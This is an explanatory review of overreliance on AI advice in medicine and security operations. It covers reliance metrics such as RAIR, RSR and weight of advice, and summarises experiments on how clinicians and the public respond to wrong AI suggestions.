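# Overreliance on AI in healthcare and cybersecurity, and its effects on perceived trust and safety

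## What is overreliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or failing to check it when a check was needed. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers first studied both in pilots, ship's crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls. Both errors now occur wherever a person makes the final decision on a machine's recommendation, as many people do in medicine and cybersecurity.

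Suppose a patient tells a general practitioner about weight loss and a change in bowel habit. The doctor estimates the chance of bowel cancer at about 2% and is inclined to wait, but a risk calculator in the practice's software puts it at 9%. If the doctor waits and the calculator is right, a tumour gets several more months to grow. Following the calculator when it is wrong puts the patient through an unpleasant, unnecessary test and makes someone else wait longer for theirs.

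Another example is an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. One of several hundred alerts in the queue shows that an employee's account logged in from a new country at three in the morning and downloaded a batch of files. An AI tool has marked the alert as harmless and added a note that the employee is travelling. The analyst can close the alert in two seconds or spend twenty minutes checking whether the employee is abroad. Closing it is probably fine, but if the login was malicious, the intruder keeps access to the account.

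### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two papers about automation in general. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the person left in charge of it, which can lead that person to misuse or disuse the automation.

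Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and blamed designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. For example, if a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and 10 in every 100,000 events are attacks, it will raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. An analyst who has just closed ninety false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and will sooner or later dismiss a real one.

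*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied the second half of the framework by distinguishing trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Beliefs about a system shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone may also distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it is the best option available.

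Researchers draw the line between trust and reliance in different places. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) follows an older tradition that defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is close to describing an action. Lee and See's definition suits measurement better because it lets researchers see when trust and reliance differ. Questionnaires about reliance match behaviour only partly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI.

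Relying on automation too much or too little can cause harm. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefit.

Trust should match a system's real capability, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the capability and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe two other properties of trust that matter in practice. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability: with poor resolution, a large drop in a system's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Suppose software that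 reads photographs of skin is right 95% of the time on common moles but 60% of the time on a rare kind of tumour. A dermatologist who places the same high trust in it for both may be well calibrated on average but overtrust it for the patients who most need a second opinion. Calibration is therefore more useful when judged case by case. For AI models themselves, calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

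Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over evidence that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the AI advised it, such as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose or an analyst disconnects a healthy server. In an omission error, a person misses something because the AI did not flag it, such as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked or an analyst never opens the log of an intrusion that raised no alarm. Omission errors are much harder to count because they may leave no record until the tumour or intruder is found some other way, whereas commission errors leave a record of the order or action.

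### Two fields with the same problem, and one difference

Clinicians who read screening images and security analysts who review alerts both do triage, which means sorting many cases quickly, by urgency or into harmful and harmless. Nearly all the cases are harmless, but a rare miss can lead to a death or the loss of a company's data. These conditions make it easy to rely too much on AI. Accepting an AI's judgment that a case is harmless is almost always correct, so each acceptance reinforces the habit. Clinicians and analysts learn about the exceptions late, if at all, because a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or two and a quiet intrusion may never be detected.

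A security team faces an opponent who, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the software used for detection. An attacker can get the same security product that the target uses, test malicious files against it until one passes, and then send that file.

Past accuracy is a less reliable guide to future accuracy in cybersecurity than in medicine, because attackers can deliberately target a tool's weaknesses. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern that a person could learn, from systematic errors, which a person might come to recognise. If a medical AI has a systematic weakness on an uncommon condition, patients with that condition still arrive at whatever rate it occurs, so last year's error rate is a fair guide to this year's. Scanners and patient populations change, but nobody steers those changes towards the software's weak point. In security, a tool that was right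 on 99% of last year's alerts may be wrong on nearly all the alerts that a competent attacker causes this month. An analyst whose trust rests on the 99% figure will then overtrust the tool during the attack.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI measures their reliance on it, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad. A person who agrees 90% of the time with a system that is right 90% of the time may be accepting only the correct advice, or may be agreeing without evaluating it. The accuracy of people's final decisions, the measure researchers use most, has a similar limitation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported final accuracy and eight reported agreement.

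Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance on AI advice. A person answers without help, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The calculation includes only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

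Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues treat a perfect score on both as a theoretical limit, because nobody can spot errors that have no pattern.

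An invented example with 100 cases shows how the numbers fit together.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the person did next | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Kept the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | Adopted the AI's answer in 15 | 15 |
| Only the person | 10 | Kept their own answer in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Stayed wrong | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

RAIR is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and RSR is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The person alone would have been right in 70 cases, the AI alone in 80, and the two together in 79. The advice helped the person considerably, but the hospital or company would have done slightly better letting the AI decide. The person rightly rejected bad advice four times and wrongly rejected good advice five times. Human review beats the AI alone only when the right rejections outnumber the wrong ones.

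Consider two other people facing the same 100 cases. One follows the AI almost blindly, adopting 19 of the 20 good corrections and keeping none of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicted. The other is a sceptic who adopts only 10 of the 20 and keeps 9 of the 10. Both also finish with 79% accuracy, so that score doesn't show which of them needs to learn to doubt the AI and which needs to learn to listen to it.

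In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer exam-style questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so the physicians were not simply deferring, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant wrongly contradicted it. The RSR figure is based on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Small samples are a standing problem with RSR because there are fewer cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right as the AI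 improves, which makes the most important error harder to measure.

Experimenters can get around this by giving people more bad advice than the AI normally would. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their classifier was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict had an RSR of 72% and an RAIR of 30%, so they rejected good corrections far more often than they accepted bad ones. This is clear underreliance, but it is hard to know how much of it would carry over to a hospital tool that is wrong once in fifty cases and that its users have known for a year.

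The two measures can also move in opposite directions, which is the best argument for reporting both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People became more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

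### What counts as overreliance

Researchers disagree on which cases count as overreliance. In about half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, overreliance covers every case in which a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. The other large group of studies follows Schemmer and colleagues, who count only those in which the person was right to begin with.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the reported rate. In the 100-case example, the AI is wrong 20 times. If the questions have only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer. On the broad definition, the person then overrelied in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, which includes six abandoned right answers and ten shared mistakes. On the narrow definition, the person overrelied in 6 of 10 cases, or 60%. For underreliance, the broad definition gives 5 of 80 cases,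 or about 6%, and the narrow one gives 5 of 20, or 25%. A smaller group of studies uses a third scheme, based on whether the technology's influence on the user was helpful or harmful. In that scheme, a person who was wrong and rightly followed the AI has shown "beneficial over-reliance", although neither of the other definitions would count this as overreliance. Anyone comparing rates from two papers has to check which cases each one included in the denominator.

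Schemmer and colleagues have a sensible reason for leaving out cases of agreement. If the person and the AI both say "harmless" and the final answer is "harmless", nobody can tell whom the person relied on. There is also a moral difference between an AI that talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis and one that fails to correct a doctor who was already wrong. But the exclusion means that RAIR and RSR do not capture any harm caused by agreement itself, which matters in triage work. An analyst who glances at an alert, thinks it looks harmless and sees the AI agree will probably stop there. Without that confirmation, the analyst might have kept a doubt and opened the log. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely.

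These measures also don't show whether someone was right by luck. A doctor who accepts a correct recommendation without reading it gets the same score as one who checked it against the patient's notes. To detect a failure to check, researchers have to record whether people opened the underlying evidence and how long they spent on it.

### Weight of advice

Much advice in medicine comes as a number, such as a probability or a dose, and people can follow a number part of the way. For these cases researchers use the weight of advice:

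Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the general practitioner from the opening, who began at 2% and saw the calculator's 9%, settles on 5.5%, the doctor has moved 3.5 of a possible 7 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. This happened with 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, and the researchers excluded them. People occasionally overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives a value above 1 or below 0, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps under 5%.

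Laboratory studies usually find that people give too little weight to advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. In the first experiments to use the index, people estimated numbers of infected cattle, and the weight they gave advice mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3.

Clinicians seem to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners written patient cases along with estimates from QCancer, a cancer risk calculator included in some British practices' software. On average, the doctors gave the algorithm about as much weight as their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm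 a weight of 0.44 and another clinician a weight of 0.31.

Whether figures like these are high or low depends on the benchmark. By convention, a weight below 0.5 counts as discounting the advice, because averaging two estimates gives the best accuracy when judge and adviser come from the same population and so are equally good on average. An algorithm derived from millions of records does not come from the same population as a family doctor, so the ideal weight may be well above 0.5, or well below it if the algorithm is poor. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports that physicians deciding on intensive care admissions moved 34% of the way to the advice, and calls this high, although it would count as discounting by the usual convention.

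A more serious limit for studying overreliance is that the formula ignores whether the advice is correct. A doctor who moves halfway towards a wrong number gets the same 0.5 as one who moves halfway towards a right number. Weight of advice therefore measures reliance, and can indicate overreliance only when researchers compute it separately for good and bad advice.

### What different experiments can show

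Three designs produce most of the evidence on wrong advice, and they answer different questions.

Comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none gives the cleanest estimate of harm, because people also make mistakes on their own. For example, if 40% of doctors get a case wrong after wrong advice and 30% get it wrong with no advice, the wrong advice raised the error rate by ten percentage points. This comparison does not measure the benefit of correct advice, so it cannot settle whether a hospital should use the tool.

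Other experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. The difference in accuracy can overstate the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit lost by not getting right advice. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between the two groups with advice is 30 percentage points, of which 10 are harm and 20 are lost benefit. With a different tool, the same gap could be all harm or all lost benefit, so the experiment also needs a group that works unaided to distinguish them.

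People also follow bad advice from each other, so neither comparison shows that they err because the advice comes from a machine. Researchers can test this by keeping the advice the same and changing its label. The physicians in *Do as AI say* often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, and it made no difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to follow advice.

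In the before-and-after design, the same person judges the same case first without AI help and then with it. Only this design yields RAIR, RSR and weight of advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. Its weakness is that asking for a first answer changes the reliance being measured. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis has thought about the case, and may then defend that diagnosis or spot the AI's mistake more readily. In practice, many tools show their output with the scan or alert, so users never form an independent first opinion. Some people would also change their minds on a second look without advice, so a careful experiment needs a control group that gets a second look but no advice.

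Twenty of those 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers for tasks such as classifying birds, judging loan applications and planning trips. A few of the tasks were medical, and none came from cybersecurity.

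## How often do clinicians accept wrong AI advice?

Experiments with doctors and other health professionals give rates from 7% to 80%. The researchers counted different things and made the advice wrong in different ways, so each rate means little unless you know how the experiment was designed.

### Mammograms

The 80% comes from an experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

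When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, radiologists at every experience level chose it about 80% of the time. When the AI suggested a wrong category, inexperienced radiologists were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists on 24.8%, and very experienced radiologists on 45.5%.

The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists compares wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so not all of it is harm. It also doesn't mean that AI made them miss four cancers in five, because a wrong category doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both send the woman back to routine screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that tools in clinical use make far fewer errors than the experiment's 12 in 40, and that no patient's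 care depended on the readings. In Sánchez's view, the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often it does so in a screening clinic.

In a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service interpreted 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Missing a cancer that the AI also missed is an omission error. Eye trackers showed slightly fewer fixations on these images with the AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 alone.

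On 14 harmless cases that the AI had flagged, however, the readers did better with the AI, correctly dismissing 39% compared with 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, which had given three spots suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The readers may have found the low scores reassuring. Or they may simply have called fewer women back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and increase correct dismissals. With ten readers, and with the AI always in the second round, it is hard to separate these explanations.

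### Diagnoses from a chatbot

Clinicians can quickly inspect a mark on an image, but checking the argument that comes with a language model's diagnosis can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of advice, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

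The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians were offered the unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

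Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI: 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the error group received good advice on half of its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole raw gap of 11.6 points came from the three cases with bad advice, where the gap would have been about 23 points. Some physicians in the error group never saw an error, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Scores also varied much more in the error group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7),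 which is consistent with some cases going badly wrong and others going as usual.

The gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and any benefit from good advice, because neither group worked without AI. That benefit may be small. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult vignettes with GPT-4 and 74% without it. But Goh's trial used other cases and an older model, so only a group without AI in the original trial could show how large the benefit was there. A follow-up to the original trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also had no group without AI. It tested a remedy by giving 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases.

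*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* covers 185 medical students who had not yet begun their clinical placements. Their accuracy rose overall when they used AI, with the largest gains among those who had been weakest. But while 65 students improved, 26 got worse. Students in both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but apparently not whether it had improved their accuracy.

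### Right judgements overturned

The lowest figure, 7%, comes from pathology. Before a laboratory runs genetic tests on a tumour sample, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells, because too few can cause a false negative. People are poor at this kind of visual estimate, and software is often better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage on 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the images came from several sources and it had trained on only one.

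Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA test. In 560 judgements made with the AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, which is 7% of the 560. The researchers note that an older review of decision support in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

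On this measure, the AI's advice changed experts' decisions from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, but it also made their estimates more accurate. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both can happen because a small shift in the wrong direction near the threshold can change a decision, while a large improvement far from it does not. The 7% is a little uncertain because estimates near the threshold can also cross it without advice. An expert who estimates 26% one day might estimate 24% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure how often that happens.

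For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. They abandoned a right judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting mistakes were larger with it, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time, 54% of the way by the researchers' measure instead of 48%. The difference in the size of the mistakes is suggestive at best, because it rests on 38 cases and a countdown only crudely imitates the pressure of a heavy workload of slides.

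Rosbach and colleagues also measured the weight of good and bad advice separately. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could therefore tell good estimates from bad ones to a considerable degree, but they still moved nearly a third of the way towards estimates that were worse than their own.

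A study of radiographers estimates harm more directly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers online in 2021 and asked them whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. Each participant judged three examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and a confidence percentage. The AI had performed well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used in the study, and it gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

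When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% without AI to 49.4% after all the feedback, and the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers. Both declines were far smaller than the gap between right and wrong advice in the mammogram experiment.

These numbers are noisy. The final accuracy figures for wrong advice rest on 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified staff. Forty of the 94 participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone, and the initial accuracy of all participants together was 52% on a yes-or-no question, hardly better than guessing. Unaided, they did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%), so many of its mistakes were on images that people could read for themselves, which should have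 made the mistakes easier to catch.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI system and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

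The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and would have let 17% go ahead. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Counting those requests is reasonable on a ward where a senior doctor is available, but otherwise it overstates how many unsafe doses would be stopped.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would let through about three unsafe ones and stop about 284 safe ones. Not all of those 284 decisions would be mistakes, because there is no agreed best dose in sepsis and the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely. But stopping so many safe recommendations would still remove much of the value of a tool that gave good advice.

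Counting accepted and rejected recommendations misses some of the advice's influence, because physicians who stopped an unsafe dose could still be influenced by it. Their own vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had in mind, so larger shifts were possible. But the weight physicians gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

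In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Dratsch and colleagues scored this bias at 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

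Less experienced readers were also more easily misled by false alarms on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found that a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. This estimate also needs a larger sample.

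Clinicians who accept wrong AI advice less often may be accepting less AI advice of any kind. In the pathology experiment, the most experienced group gave the AI's estimates less weight than the least experienced group did, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that such experts may also reject good advice. In the radiography study, students said that they had changed their minds after the AI's verdict in 32.7% of cases, and qualified staff in 19.3%. Yet the qualified staff gained slightly more than the students from right advice and lost less from wrong advice, so they seem to have been more selective about when to change their minds. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

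Festor and colleagues found that junior and senior intensive care physicians stopped unsafe dose recommendations at similar rates, 79% and 83%, but juniors wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in only 28%. When those requests are included, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. An inexperienced doctor who knows when to ask for help may be no more dangerous than an experienced one who doesn't, provided that a colleague is available.

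Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong AI advice. In the mammogram study, even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion from the AI.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | Wrong category after a wrong suggestion | 80% (inexperienced), 55% (very experienced) |
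| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | Fall in sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed | 32 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Score gap between groups, over all six cases | 12 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | Right judgements lost to wrong advice, out of all judgements | 7% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations | Fall in accuracy on examinations that the AI got wrong | 10 points (students), 4 points (qualified) |
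| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 recommendations | Unsafe doses that physicians would not have stopped | 17% |

The denominator alone can account for most of the range. In the earlier 100-case example, the rate of overreliance was 80% on the broad definition, which the mammogram figure uses, and 60% on the narrow one. The same behaviour gives a rate of 6% when counted out of all cases, as the pathology researchers did. In real data, the dermatology physicians described earlier gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant wrongly contradicted it, but in only 3% of all their decisions.

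The advice in these experiments was also wrong more often than in practice, at least 30% of the time in every one. If clinicians accepted half of all wrong advice, a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would mislead them 150 times in 1,000, and a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases would mislead them 10 times. The experiments therefore probably overstate how many errors clinicians accept in total. But they may understate how readily a clinician would accept any particular error, because a doctor whose software has been right for months has much less reason to be on guard than one who sees an error in every third case.

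Some errors are much easier to spot than others. An intensive-care physician knows roughly what a normal dose looks like, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses in their study may have made physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are. The 19 physicians whose eye movements they could track looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often, so they seem to have recognised the bad doses on sight. A pathologist who sees an estimate of 30% when the truth is 20% would have to count the cells to spot the error.

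It is less clear whether clinicians would accept wrong advice more or less often when the stakes are real. No patient's treatment depended on these decisions, and people who click through images for a study may be less careful than they are at work. But the intensive-care physicians had no time pressure and considered one patient at a time, which is rare on real wards.

### Evidence from live clinical use

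There is little direct evidence from routine care. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and concluded that the studies do not establish how often reliance on AI harms patients in routine practice, or how severely. Some fields also lack experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound operators, nobody has yet tested how they respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient.

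The rate is hard to measure, partly because hospital software can record whether a doctor accepted a recommendation but not whether it was right, which someone has to determine later, case by case. Even when patient outcomes reveal an error, doctors may not learn from them, a problem that Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examine in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

Large trials in working clinics give indirect evidence of how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). If radiologists overlooked some cancers because the software had not marked them, other gains made up for it. This is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show how many cancers were overlooked for that reason.

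A much smaller experiment with live patients shows why results from stored images may not carry over. Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the thyroids of the same five patients with ultrasound and decide who needed a biopsy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports that the operators' decisions were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% after. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on which operator held the probe, because the probe's angle and pressure change the image the software receives.

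Clinicians also report encountering wrong AI advice in real consultations. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with general practice trainees in Germany, most participants had seen false information, contradictions or invented references in a chatbot's output. Three described a case in which the output had nearly swayed them. One trainee said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Interviews like these would miss any error that a doctor accepted without noticing.

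The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol in the medical journal *BMJ*, cited by Sánchez. Such claims will capture only a small part of the wrong advice that clinicians accept, because a claim requires that a patient was harmed and that someone connects the harm with the software.

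## Do patients and the public rely too much on medical chatbots?

A doctor who doubts an AI's suggestion can look at the scan again, read the patient's notes or ask a colleague. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a bad headache usually can't do any of this. They also don't know which details matter or what a good answer would contain.

The narrow definition of overreliance counts only cases where people abandon a right answer. It misses much of what can go wrong for patients, because most have no correct diagnosis of their own to abandon. A more useful test is whether patients get a chatbot's answer checked when it needs checking, which for most people means seeing a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly advises against a visit, a patient who believes it also loses the best chance of discovering the mistake. Patients also decide what to tell the chatbot, so its answer may be wrong because they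 left out an important symptom.

People often find poor answers from medical chatbots credible, but there is much less evidence on how often they act on them. Someone can believe an answer, or even intend to follow it, without following it. In a large randomised experiment, people also failed to use many of the good suggestions they received.

### Do poor answers seem credible?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health questions, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Online participants then each read ten questions, each paired with one answer from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI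 answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Nothing in that reply would alert a reader without medical training to the error.

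In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Average trustworthiness scores out of 5 were 4.06 for the low-accuracy AI answers, 4.26 for the high-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The difference between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was not significant, so participants trusted the two about equally.

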